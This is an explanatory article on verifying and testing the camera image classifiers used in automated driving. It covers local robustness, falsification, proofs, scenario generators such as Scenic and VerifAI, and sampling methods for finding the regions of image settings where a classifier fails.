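# Formal verification of image classifiers used for object detection in automated driving

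## Image classifiers in driving perception and what verifying them means

Neural networks in automated vehicles turn camera images into labels such as "car", "pedestrian" or "stop sign", and the braking and steering software relies on these labels. Formally verifying such a network means trying to establish, by systematic search or mathematical proof, which images it labels correctly and which it does not. Engineers have long verified chips and conventional programs against a written specification of correct behaviour, but image classification has no such specification. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) that the ideal is to match the labels a human would give. Nobody has yet written that ideal as a formula.

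The example used here is a scene from *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, a University of California, Berkeley study by Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017). A car is stopped ahead on a two-lane road, and the camera of an approaching vehicle takes a colour picture of it, 1000 pixels wide and 600 high. The correct label for the picture is "car".

### From pixels to a label

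The network receives the picture as a 1000 × 600 × 3 array of whole numbers from 0 to 255, with one number each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes this array through a series of layers, each computing a new array from the previous one. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018) breaks a convolutional layer into three steps.

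The convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the array. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the kernel by the weights, sums the products and adds a constant. A kernel of 3 × 3 pixels over three colours has 27 weights, and its output is large where the part of the picture under it resembles the pattern in those weights, such as the edge between a dark tyre and bright asphalt. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x), then replaces every negative number with zero. Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum. Max-pooling then divides the result into small blocks and keeps only the largest number in each, so the array shrinks and the exact position of an edge matters less.

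After several rounds of this, one or more fully connected layers combine all the remaining numbers. The final layer outputs one score per label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score. Dreossi and colleagues trained a small network of this type to distinguish simulated road images that contain a cow from those that don't. Its input is 128 × 128 × 3 numbers, which three rounds of convolution and pooling reduce to 16 × 16 × 64. Later layers reduce these to 128 numbers and then to two scores.

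A training procedure adjusts the network's weights, which no engineer chooses directly, until the outputs match the labels on a large collection of example images. The network's output for any other image is a by-product of that fit.

### Classifiers and detectors

A network of this kind is an image classifier, which assigns one label to the whole picture, so "car" is correct whether the car is in the left lane or the right. An object detector must also locate objects. *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv et al., 2024) represents a detector's output as a set of tuples (x, y, h, w, c), where x and y give the corner of a box, h and w its height and width, and c the label of the object inside. Detectors usually also give each box a confidence score.

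A predicted box almost never coincides with the true one, so researchers measure the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the stationary car fills a box 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and the detector outputs a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 4,800 pixels and together cover 7,200, which gives an IoU of 0.67. A common rule accepts any box with an IoU above 0.5, so a box of the right size can be shifted sideways by almost a third of its width and still count as correct. A detector can also miss the car, mislabel it, or report a car where the road is empty, whereas a classifier's only possible error is a wrong label.

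Detection still relies heavily on classifiers. In the simplest case, a classifier checks whether an obstacle is present. For example, the classifier in Dreossi and colleagues' emergency braking system labels the whole camera image "car" or "no car".

In other systems, a classifier labels regions that another component has cropped. R-CNN, the detector that Girshick, Donahue and colleagues introduced in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), generates about 2,000 candidate regions per image, stretches each to 227 × 227 pixels and passes it through a CNN. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) counts the descendants of this design as one of the two main families of detectors. The other family skips the candidate regions. YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), for example, lays a coarse grid over the image and predicts boxes, labels and confidence scores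 for all cells in a single pass. Driving software still uses classifiers on crops for tasks with many similar labels. The Autoware Foundation's *autoware_traffic_light_classifier*, part of an open-source driving system, labels cropped pictures of traffic lights. In NVIDIA's *Classifying Traffic Signs and Traffic Lights with SignNet and LightNet DNNs*, one network finds the lights and signs and two others label them, covering 300 American and 200 European sign types.

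Developers can also remove a classifier's last layers and use the rest as the backbone of a detector, the part that computes general features from pixels. *R-CNN minus R* (2015) calls the shortened network a "beheaded" CNN. New layers on top then turn the features into boxes and labels. Camera systems for driving now also use transformers, networks that compare patches of an image with one another. According to *Geometry-Grounded Unified 3D Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), these systems still commonly start from a general-purpose backbone, either a CNN or a transformer, pretrained on another task.

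The way a driving system uses a classifier determines how far a finding about the classifier applies to the vehicle. If the classifier performs a yes/no check, the finding applies directly. If it labels crops from an earlier stage, the finding applies only when the crop is correct, and a car that the earlier stage misses never reaches the classifier. If it serves as a detector's backbone, the finding applies even less directly, because the new layers compute different outputs from the same features.

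### ImageNet

The Berkeley studies used two classifiers trained on ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) and the later Inception-v3. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database of English. In August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Its makers gathered candidate images through search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each one contained the named object. The yearly ImageNet competition used a subset with 1,000 categories and, from 2012 to 2014, 1,281,167 training images. The phrase "trained on ImageNet" usually refers to this subset.

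Researchers reused such networks because images with labeled boxes were scarce. Drawing a tight box around every car in a photograph takes much longer than confirming that the photograph contains a car, so detection datasets stayed small. PASCAL VOC, the standard detection benchmark of the time, had 21,738 images in 2012. Girshick and colleagues judged the available detection data too scarce to train a large CNN. They trained theirs on ImageNet first, replaced the final layer of 1,000 labels with one for the 20 PASCAL classes plus background, and continued training on the detection images. This second stage, called fine-tuning, raised the detector's mean average precision, a summary score, by 8 percentage points. Road images with boxes were scarce for the same reason, and ready-made ImageNet networks were free to download.

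The competition's pictures are an imperfect match for driving, where objects fill far less of the image. In the competition's average category, the object covers 35.8% of the picture. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the pinhole camera formula for an object's width in the image as fX/Z, where f is the focal length, X the real width and Z the distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high at a distance of 50 metres spans 36 by 30 pixels, about 0.2% of a 1000 × 600 frame.

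### Errors, error regions and local robustness

A classifier can't be verified by running it on every possible picture, because there are too many. Each of the 1,800,000 numbers in a 1000 × 600 colour picture can take 256 values, so there are 256^1,800,000 pictures, a number more than four million digits long. Shrinking the picture to the 227 × 227 pixels that R-CNN's network takes still leaves 256^154,587. Checking only near-copies of one photograph doesn't help much either. If every number can rise by one, fall by one or stay the same, the photograph has up to 3^1,800,000 variants.

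Most possible input images are coloured noise that no camera will record. Dreossi and colleagues therefore generated test images from three parameters: the car's lateral position, its distance and the brightness. This also works around the lack of a specification, because a tester who has placed a car in the image knows that the correct label is "car". A hundred values for each parameter give a million images, which a computer can check, but images with values in between remain unchecked.

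A counterexample is a concrete input that breaks the stated requirement, such as a picture that receives the wrong label. If the requirement concerns the vehicle, such as never hitting the car ahead, a counterexample can also be a whole run of the vehicle. An error region is a connected range of image parameters or pixel changes in which the network's output is wrong throughout. For example, a network might output "no car" whenever the car stands in the middle of the road, at dusk, between 40 and 45 metres away. A vehicle approaching at 25 metres per second with a camera that takes 30 frames per second records six frames in those five metres, and the network misclassifies all six. Six errors scattered over a whole journey would do less harm, since software that compares successive frames could discard them.

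Local robustness is the property researchers most often try to prove. A classifier N is locally robust at an image x, for a distance δ, if N(x′) = N(x) for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ. Distance is often measured as the largest change to any single number in the array, so δ = 2 allows every colour value to change by up to two steps. Huang and colleagues assume that δ is small enough for a human to give all these images the same label. The definition does not require the network's answers to be correct. A network that outputs "no car" for the photograph of the stationary car and for every image within δ of it is locally robust at that photograph, although all those answers are wrong. Local robustness rules out errors in the region around an image only if the network also classifies that image correctly.

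### Four kinds of evidence

Most published figures on classifiers are test-set accuracies. Testers run the network on labelled images from outside the training data, add up the missed cars and false alarms, and divide by the number of images to get the error rate. The Autoware Foundation lists an accuracy of 99.81% for one of its networks on vehicle traffic lights, or about 19 errors in 10,000 test images. This is a fair estimate of how often the network errs on Japanese traffic lights like those in the test set. It doesn't show whether the errors are scattered or all occur under one condition, such as a low sun, and it is no guarantee that the network will classify any particular image correctly.

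Falsification is a systematic search for counterexamples, which can concentrate on conditions where trouble is likely. A single misclassified picture refutes the claim that a network recognises the stationary car at every distance from 10 to 60 metres, and anyone can check the result by running the network on that picture again. However long the search runs, failing to find a counterexample does not prove the claim. Kouvaros and Lomuscio raise this objection to heuristic searches, which are not guaranteed to find a misclassification even if one exists.

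A proof of correctness rules out counterexamples everywhere in a stated set of inputs, including images nobody has tested. Elboher and colleagues formulate the task of the verifier (the program that attempts the proof) as showing that no image satisfies the input condition while its output violates the requirement. The verifier calculates with whole sets of images at once, for example by bound propagation, which computes lower and upper limits on the classifier's scores. If the lowest possible score for "car" is above the highest possible score for "no car", the answer is "car" for every image in the set. A verifier has to be sound, so it must never report a false property as proved. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also want it to be complete, so that with enough computing time it finds a counterexample whenever there is one; an incomplete verifier may end with "unknown". Proofs are limited in the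 size of network they can handle and the range of images they cover. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's experiments used a network for handwritten digits, and a proof for every near-copy of one road photograph does not extend to the same car ten metres further on.

When a proof is infeasible, a probabilistic guarantee can bound the error rate. Testers draw n pictures independently from a stated distribution of positions, distances and brightness levels, and find no errors. If the true error rate were ε or more, the chance of finding none would be at most (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.1% and n = 4,603, that chance is just under 1%, so the testers can state with 99% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. The calculation does not depend on the number of pixels, so the method can be used on networks too large for any proof. But the remaining 0.1% may form one connected error region, and the guarantee no longer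 holds if road conditions follow a different distribution from the one sampled.

Research on whether ImageNet classifiers recognise cars on the road began with falsification by Dreossi and colleagues in 2017. Proofs for detectors came later. *VerifIoU* (2024) bounded the IoU of a single box around an airport runway. The detector in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) was still a scaled-down YOLO that takes 52 × 52 pixel images.

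## Choosing the road images to check

A tester can search a few image parameters, such as the car's distance, instead of all possible pictures, but this requires a program that turns any setting of those parameters into a picture. The results apply only to pictures the program can produce. The same limit applies to proofs that cover an image generator and the network together.

### From three numbers to a picture

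Dreossi and colleagues define two functions that link parameter settings and road pictures. The abstract set A contains all parameter settings, and X̃ is the set of road pictures under study. The concretization function γ: A → X̃ turns a setting into a picture. The abstraction function α: X̃ → A maps a picture back to its setting. It must be injective, meaning that two different pictures never share a setting.

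In their example, A is the cube [0, 1]³, and a setting is a triple (a₁, a₂, a₃) for lateral position, distance and brightness. γ(0, 0, 0) shows the car on the left, close to the camera, in a dark image. In γ(1, 0, 0), the car is on the right and nothing else has changed. In γ(1, 1, 1), it is on the right, far away, in a bright image. The other corners combine the same extremes. For example, γ(0, 1, 0) shows a distant car on the left in a dark image. Settings inside the cube give intermediate images, such as γ(0.5, 0.2, 0.2), a fairly dark image with the car in the middle of the road.

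If f is the classifier, then f(γ(a)) is its output for the setting a. Every picture in the example contains a car, so every "no car" output is an error. The combined function takes three numbers as input instead of 1,800,000, so a tester can plot its errors as points in a cube.

Someone still has to match the scale from 0 to 1 to actual distances, which Dreossi and colleagues did by hand. They pair 40 metres with a₂ = 0.2, 45 metres with 0.225 and 56 metres with 0.28, so a₂ = 1 corresponds to 200 metres. At that distance, the car that spanned 36 by 30 pixels at 50 metres in the pinhole camera example spans about 9 by 8. Shrinking the 1000 × 600 frame to 227 × 227 reduces the car to about 2 by 3 pixels. The correct label is still "car", but no person could confirm it from the shrunken picture, so it makes little sense to count a miss against the network.

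Perspective complicates the link further. With the same camera mounted 1.5 metres above a flat road, the point where a car touches the road lies 1,500/Z pixels below the horizon at a distance of Z metres. That is 150 pixels at 10 metres and 15 pixels at 100 metres. The halfway point in the picture, 82.5 pixels below the horizon, corresponds to 18 metres. A program that moves the car evenly up the picture therefore puts a₂ = 0.5 at 18 metres, and a tester who reads it as 55 metres, the midpoint of the two distances, will report an error region in the wrong place.

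### Pasting a car onto a photograph

The Berkeley image generator pastes a picture of a car onto a photograph of a road. In *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) first locate the road's sidelines and its vanishing point, where the parallel edges of the road appear to meet. The program then places the car between the sidelines. As the distance parameter approaches 1, the program moves the car towards the vanishing point and shrinks it along lines that converge there, keeping its proportions. This gives the right size on a flat road, because a car's width in the picture and its distance below the horizon are both proportional to 1/Z, so a car half as far below the horizon should be half as wide. The third parameter in this version was contrast, while the three-parameter cube above uses brightness.

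*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* by Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) expanded the generator to 14 parameters. Four set the background and the models of up to three cars, each chosen from a list. The other ten set the lateral position and distance of each car, and the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour of the whole picture. The library has 35 backgrounds, including desert, forest and freeway scenes, and 36 car models seen from the front or rear. For each background, a user draws a trapezoid on the road to mark where cars may stand and sets the car's size at the near and far edges. The program interpolates the sizes in between.

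Even images with only one car allow 1,260 combinations of background and car model, and an error found with one combination may not occur with another. The 2017 case study used one countryside background and one Honda Civic, and it cautions that a full comparison of networks would need many combinations.

Because the program places the car in the image, both the label and the exact box around the car are known. The label "no car" is less certain, because the background photograph may already contain a car.

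Pasting a car into a photograph does not reproduce most effects of light. Lowering the brightness darkens the whole picture, whereas at real dusk the sky darkens, tail lights come on and the asphalt reflects them. The pasted car also keeps the lighting of the photograph it came from. If it casts no shadow and seems to float, a network may miss it even though it would recognise a real car in the same place, which is a false error. A crisp outline may instead make the pasted car easier to detect than a real one, which would hide a real error. One simple control is to paste a patch of asphalt with the same kind of outline and check whether the network classifies it as a car.

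Current rendering tools remove some of these artefacts. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserts 3D models of cars and pedestrians into recorded driving scenes. Its program estimates the road surface from laser measurements, renders the object using the camera's calibration and adds a shadow where the object touches the ground. It hides any part of the object that lies behind something nearer, then matches the blur, noise and colour of the surrounding photograph. A final automatic check confirms that no pixel has changed outside the object and its shadow, so the original photograph serves as an exact control for the edited one.

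The benchmark tests networks that plan a vehicle's path, but its pictures would also suit a classifier. They leave out direct sunlight and the shadows it casts, so they can't be used to test the effect of a low sun. They also include only seven models of vehicles, compared with 42 of people.

Theodoridis and colleagues checked for artefacts by inspecting 100 views by hand. They found no object wrongly hidden or drawn in front of another, which puts the rate of such mistakes below 3% with 95% confidence. They also ran a separate object detector, which found 99.3% of the inserted objects. This is good evidence that a planner had something recognisable to react to, but it is weaker support for a classifier test, where a missed object could be a bad rendering or the kind of error the tester is looking for. Discarding all pictures that a detector fails on would remove the hard cases along with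 the faulty ones.

### Simulators, Scenic and VerifAI

A driving simulator computes the whole image from a 3D scene, so the tester can turn objects as well as move them. In a second braking experiment, Dreossi and colleagues used a simulator from the online school Udacity to place a cow on the road. They varied its rotation, its sideways position (by up to 4 metres either way) and the strength of the red channel. Labels and boxes are again exact, because the simulator places every object and computes which pixels it covers.

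A simulator's developers decide which conditions it includes. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, note that simulators offer a fixed list of conditions and that adding one takes considerable development work. Simulated images also look different from photographs. A network trained on photographs may miss a car because of how the simulator draws paint or asphalt, and an uncluttered simulated scene may hide errors that would occur on a real street. Theodoridis and colleagues avoided the widely used simulator CARLA for this reason. Showing that simulated failures also occur on real roads requires separate evidence.

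With many objects, a box of parameters becomes a poor description of what to test. If a program picks positions and headings for twelve cars independently, some will overlap and others will stand sideways across the lane. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, designed a programming language for this problem. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes. After a line that loads the simulator's roads and objects, the stationary-car example needs only this:

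```
ego = Car
Car offset by (Range(-3, 3), Range(10, 60)),
    facing Range(-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection
```

The first line creates the car that carries the camera. The rest creates another car, up to 3 metres to either side and 10 to 60 metres ahead, within 5 degrees of the direction of the road. `Range` picks a value at random, with every value in the interval equally likely. Properties that the program doesn't mention take default values. In the paper's setup for the video game Grand Theft Auto V, these include a random choice among 13 car models, a colour drawn from real-world statistics, and one of the game's 14 weather types.

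By default, Scenic also requires objects to stay inside the scene, not overlap and be visible from the camera car. Users can add requirements that must hold in every scene or in at least a given share of scenes. The software samples scenes and discards those that break a requirement. In the Scenic paper's experiments, each usable scene took at most a few hundred attempts and a few seconds.

The visibility rule affects whether the labels are correct. Early versions of Scenic treated objects as simple boxes and ignored whether one hid another, so a car entirely behind a truck could count as visible. The image would then be labeled "car" without showing one, and a classifier's correct answer of "no car" would be counted as an error. Version 3 uses detailed shapes and accounts for objects that hide others.

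Scenic passes each scene to a simulator, which draws the picture, so a program can vary only what the simulator exposes. In Grand Theft Auto V, for example, it can change a car's colour but not its shape. Scenic's *Supported Simulators* lists interfaces to CARLA and other simulators.

Because a program is short, a tester can write one for each condition of interest. Fremont and colleagues trained a detector on 4,000 game images and tested it at noon in sunshine and at midnight in rain. Precision, the share of predicted boxes that were correct, fell from 85.7% to 72.8%. Recall, the share of cars found, fell only from 94.3% to 92.8%. In this test, darkness and rain mostly added false boxes and caused few additional missed cars. In a braking system, these errors would lead to needless braking more than to collisions. The default weather distribution made rain rarer than sunshine, so a single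 test set drawn from it would have made the difference harder to see.

The toolkit VerifAI, which Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues presented in *VERIFAI* (2019), adds a search to such programs. The user defines the parameters either as a combination of numerical ranges and lists or as a Scenic program. One module picks settings, using sampling methods that range from random draws to searches guided by earlier results, and sends them to the simulator. Another scores each run against a stated requirement. The toolkit stores every counterexample as a row in an error table, with one column per parameter, so that the user can look for what the failures have in common.

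In one example, a car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. The search could change the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the approaching car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. The search could discover the effect of the vehicle's colour only because colour was one of the parameters it varied.

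### Learned image generators

Diffusion models are networks that start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears, usually guided by text or another image. They can produce conditions that no simulator offers, but the tester no longer knows for certain what the picture contains.

Baresi and colleagues used generative image models to restyle simulator images, for example with a new season or landscape, as tests for lane-keeping systems. Between 52% and 99% of the restyled images were valid, depending on the method. The best method, inpainting, keeps the road pixels and repaints everything else. To catch distorted roads, a second network marks the road in the original and restyled images, and the program rejects the restyled image if the two outlines differ too much. Baresi and colleagues report that this check left as few as 3% false positives, meaning invalid images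 accepted as valid. With the restyled images, they found 600 failures in 108 simulations, 20 times as many as with the simulator's own conditions.

A classifier test would need a different safeguard. If the program protects only the road outside the car's outline, the model may paint over the car. It may also add a parked car at the roadside, which makes the label "no car" false without changing the road's outline. Snow in these pictures changes only the camera image, not the grip of the simulated tyres.

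Other generators search directly for failures. The method in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) creates a picture and then keeps adjusting the generation process until the network under test gives a wrong answer. On road scenes, it made the detector YOLOv8 fail in all 50 attempts. But the adjustment can also erase the object. In a survey using everyday ImageNet categories such as pizza and teddy bear, people said the original object was still there in 79% of the method's pictures, compared with 46% and 29% for two older methods. The survey did not include the road scenes, so some of the 50 failures may be correct answers to altered pictures.

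Their procedure can also hide errors. It accepts a starting picture only if the network under test detects the intended object in it, so it excludes any picture in which the network misses a car from the outset.

The generator places road users more reliably when it is given their exact positions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) compares driving videos generated with and without boxes as input. Some road users were missing or in the wrong place without the boxes but appeared correctly with them. Text input is less reliable, according to the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), particularly when a test depends on precise properties of an object. Other current tools reconstruct recorded streets as 3D models and render them again with moved or added vehicles. Theodoridis and colleagues point out that this re-renders the entire image,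 so the original photograph is no longer an exact control.

For checking a "car"/"no car" classifier, real photographs with rendered objects added currently look like the best compromise, because the label is reliable and most of the picture is real. Learned generators are more useful for finding conditions that might cause errors, provided that a person looks at the failures before anyone counts them.

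### What to write down

An error rate means little without the parameters that were varied and their ranges. Suppose a network misses every car beyond 60 metres and none nearer. The error rate is 70% if the tester spreads the distances evenly from 0 to 200 metres, but zero if the range stops at 60 metres. The record should give ranges in metres and degrees, along with the formula for converting them to any scale from 0 to 1. It should also state what stayed fixed, since a test with one car colour can't reveal errors on other colours.

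The record should also list the backgrounds, the object models, the version of the simulator or generator, and how many pictures were rejected and why. Theodoridis and colleagues choose each 3D model using the scene's identifier and a fixed random seed, so others can recreate the same pictures.

The rule for calling an answer wrong needs the same care. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* requires boxes to pass the common IoU threshold of 0.5 and counts a picture as misclassified if precision or recall is below 0.75. Its pictures contain at most three cars, so missing one limits recall to two thirds and always makes the picture count as misclassified. A single false box has the same effect when the detector has also found one or two cars, but not when it has found three, since precision is then exactly 0.75.

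A classifier trained on ImageNet has 1,000 labels, including "sports car", "minivan" and "convertible", but no plain "car". The tester therefore has to list the labels that count as correct and decide whether one of them must be the network's top prediction or only among its top five.

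## Finding the regions where a classifier fails

Image parameters vary continuously, so a tester can check only a limited number of settings and has to estimate what the network does in between.

### Sampling, interpolating and re-testing

Dreossi and colleagues use a loop with five steps:

1. Choose a batch of settings in the parameter cube.
2. Generate a picture for each setting, run the classifier on it, and add the setting and the answer to a growing list.
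3. Interpolate the list. This gives a simple function that predicts the classifier's answer at any setting without a picture.
4. Choose a fresh batch of settings and compare the simple function's predictions with the classifier's actual answers.
5. If the two disagree on more than a chosen share ε of the fresh batch, go back to step 1. Otherwise stop.

The disagreement in step 4 measures the quality of the map, not of the classifier. A network that outputs "no car" for every image misses every car, but its map is perfect after one round.

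Suppose only the distance varies, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network misses the car between 0.42 and 0.55. Samples at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 return "car" except at 0.5. The tester counts "car" as 1 and "no car" as 0, joins the points with straight lines and reads any value below one half as "no car". This map has an error region from 0.375 to 0.625 and disagrees with the network at 12% of all distances. Four more samples at the midpoints all return "car", which shrinks the mapped region to between 0.4375 and 0.5625 and the disagreement to 3%. With ε = 5%, the loop would probably stop here. A second error region between 0.90 and 0.91 would raise the disagreement only to 4%, so the loop could end without sampling it.

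The loop may never end. If the border between right and wrong answers is very ragged, or ε is too small, the disagreement may stay above the threshold however many samples the tester adds. Dreossi and colleagues found that the loop always ended in practice.

The loop can also end too early. If the map is wrong for 8% of all settings, a fresh batch of 50 random settings will contain two or fewer disagreements about 23% of the time, which is few enough to pass a 5% threshold. Each additional round gives the loop another chance to stop too early. A larger batch reduces this risk, as does one final test on settings that were not used to decide when to stop. Even with 1,000 samples, the map can be inaccurate. For the two ImageNet networks in the Berkeley study, the interpolated functions disagreed with the networks on 26 and 52 of 300 random settings.

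### Spreading the samples evenly

Samples that bunch together leave gaps elsewhere. Discrepancy measures how uneven a set of points is. For a set X of m points in the unit cube, it is

D(X) = sup over all boxes B of | #(X, B)/m − vol(B) |

where #(X, B) is the number of points in the box B and vol(B) is the box's volume. The boxes have sides parallel to the axes. If 1,000 points were spread perfectly, a box filling 2% of the cube would contain 20 of them. If it contains only 5, its share of the points is 1.5 percentage points too low, and the discrepancy is at least 0.015. Much of the mathematical literature uses star discrepancy, which considers only boxes with one corner at the origin.

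Dreossi and colleagues use two low-discrepancy constructions, one of which is the Halton sequence. Each coordinate of its i-th point is found by writing i in a prime base, reversing the digits and placing them after the radix point. Each dimension uses a different prime. In base 2, the number 6 is 110, which becomes 0.011, or 3/8. In base 3, it is 20, which becomes 0.02, or 2/9. The sixth point in two dimensions is therefore (3/8, 2/9).

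In a two-dimensional lattice with m points, point i is at (i/m, {iα}), where α is an irrational number and {iα} is the part of iα after the decimal point. The table uses m = 8 and α = 0.618…, the fractional part of the golden ratio.

| i | Base 2 | Base 3 | Halton point | Lattice point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (1/2, 1/3) | (0.125, 0.618) |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | (1/4, 2/3) | (0.250, 0.236) |
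| 3 | 11 | 10 | (3/4, 1/9) | (0.375, 0.854) |
| 4 | 100 | 11 | (1/8, 4/9) | (0.500, 0.472) |
| 5 | 101 | 12 | (5/8, 7/9) | (0.625, 0.090) |
| 6 | 110 | 20 | (3/8, 2/9) | (0.750, 0.708) |
| 7 | 111 | 21 | (7/8, 5/9) | (0.875, 0.326) |
| 8 | 1000 | 22 | (1/16, 8/9) | (1.000, 0.944) |

If the first coordinate is the car's lateral position and the second is its distance, the picture generated from the first Halton point shows the car halfway across its lateral range and a third of the way along its distance range.

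The Halton sequence suits the loop because a tester can stop anywhere and later continue with the next point. The lattice needs m in advance, and changing m moves every point. *Finding Low Star Discrepancy 3D Kronecker Point Sets Using Algorithm Configuration Techniques* (2026) reports that Halton points are less suitable when the number of points is fixed from the start, and that researchers now search by computer for good sets of a given size and dimension.

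Halton points also have a small flaw. As the sequence grows, some pairs of points come closer together than an even spread allows, which Goda, Hofer and Suzuki (2025) proved for every dimension from two upwards in *Disproving the quasi-uniformity of the Halton sequences and of some Halton-type sequences*. A tester then spends effort on two nearly identical pictures, and certain interpolation methods become numerically unstable.

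### What even coverage guarantees

If a box B contains no sample, then #(X, B) = 0, so the difference in the definition is vol(B), which can't exceed D(X). Every box with a volume greater than D(X) therefore contains at least one sample. If the network is wrong throughout such a box, the search is certain to find an error.

The eight Halton points in the table leave an empty box from 1/4 to 7/8 in lateral position and from 1/3 to 7/9 in distance. The box fills 28% of the square, so eight pictures can miss an error region of that size. The tenth, eleventh and thirteenth points of the sequence fall inside it.

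General formulas give little information about the discrepancy of a particular sample. Goda and colleagues cite an upper bound for N Halton points in d dimensions that shrinks in proportion to (log N)^d/N. For 1,000 points in three dimensions, that expression is 0.33 before any constant factor, which would allow an empty box to fill a third of the cube. The real gaps are much smaller, but to measure them, the tester has to compute the largest empty box among the points used.

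A regular grid performs badly by this measure, although it looks even. In two dimensions, the largest error in a box's point count grows like √n for a square grid of n points, as it does for random points, but only like log n for the best constructions, according to *Quasi-Monte Carlo Beyond Hardy-Krause II* (2026). The grid does badly because it leaves empty space between rows. A 10 × 10 × 10 grid, for example, uses 1,000 pictures but only ten distances, say 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on. If the network misses every car at distances between 0.16 and 0.24, the error region fills 8% of the cube but contains no grid points. About 80 of 1,000 random samples would land there. The first 1,000 Halton points contain 1,000 different distances.

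Random sampling can also miss an error region by chance. A region that fills 0.3% of the space escapes 1,000 independent random samples with probability 0.997^1000, or about 5%. If a network has 20 separate regions of that size, the tester will miss one on average. Evenly spread samples are certain to hit a box-shaped region only if it is larger than the largest box that contains no samples.

However, the 5% figure holds for regions of any shape in any number of dimensions, while the discrepancy argument only covers regions that contain a large enough box parallel to the axes. A thin diagonal region, such as one where the car disappears against the background at a brightness that depends on its distance, may contain no such box. Random samples also support the probabilistic guarantee on the overall error rate, which evenly placed samples do not. Halton points are a reasonable choice for the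 map, and random points for the fresh batches in step 4.

Finding a failure in a region is also much easier than finding the region's border. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) includes a vehicle-following example where the probability of a collision is 0.845%, and the collisions occur in a small region near the edge of the conditions considered safe. A thousand random samples would contain about eight collisions, enough to show that the region exists but far too few to trace its border.

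Finding these regions gets harder as the number of parameters grows. For any N samples in a space of d parameters, the largest distance from a setting to its nearest sample shrinks no faster than N^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes eight times as many pictures with three parameters, and 16,384 times as many with the 14 parameters of the larger Berkeley generator.

### Letting earlier answers guide the search

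When settings are sampled evenly, a good network classifies most of the resulting pictures correctly. In *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Dreossi and colleagues therefore also describe an active search, which uses the network's earlier answers to choose the next setting. The search uses the network's score for "car", which contains more information than the label.

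The search models the score as a Gaussian process. This treats the scores at all settings as random variables with a joint normal distribution. A kernel function k(u, u′) specifies how closely the scores at two settings u and u′ are related, typically closely for neighbours and hardly at all for distant settings. After t pictures with scores y, the prediction μ and its variance s² at an untested setting u are

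μ(u) = k(u)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(u) = k(u, u) − k(u)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(u)

Here k(u) contains the kernel values between u and the tested settings, K contains the kernel values between each pair of tested settings, σ² is the variance of the noise in the scores, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is thus a weighted sum of earlier scores, and the uncertainty s grows with distance from the tested settings.

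The next picture is the one with the smallest lower confidence bound:

uₜ = argmin over u of [ μₜ₋₁(u) − √βₜ · sₜ₋₁(u) ]

The constant βₜ controls how the search balances exploiting known weak spots against exploring untested settings. Suppose the model predicts a score of 0.60 ± 0.05 at setting A, close to a known weak spot, and 0.80 ± 0.30 at setting B, in an untested part of the cube. The search tests the setting with the smaller lower bound. With √βₜ = 0.5, the lower bounds are 0.575 for A and 0.65 for B, so it tests A. With √βₜ = 2, they are 0.50 and 0.20, so it tests B.

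A search that exploits too much keeps finding the same failure. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a motion planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path. A full grid of 1,331 simulations had revealed two groups of failures. With a greedy selection rule and a continuous measure of danger, the search missed one of the groups in 5 of 10 runs. Thompson sampling, which draws a random function from the Gaussian process and tests its worst point, found both groups in every run, using fewer than 100 simulations on average.

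Random sampling would also save most of the full grid's simulations. The two groups contained 52 and 56 of the 1,331 settings, so random draws from the grid would find both after about 37 simulations on average. The full grid also shows how far each group extends, while the search stopped at one example of each. An active search has a clearer advantage when each group makes up much less than 4% of the settings, or when the tester needs to find the border of an error region as well as a point inside it.

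Later methods target that border. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that works with right-or-wrong answers. The paper applies it to a CNN that finds runways in flight-simulator images, varying the approach angle and distance. Each round tests three settings: one where the model is most uncertain, one on the estimated border between success and failure, and one inside a predicted failure region. All three choices favour conditions likely in real flight.

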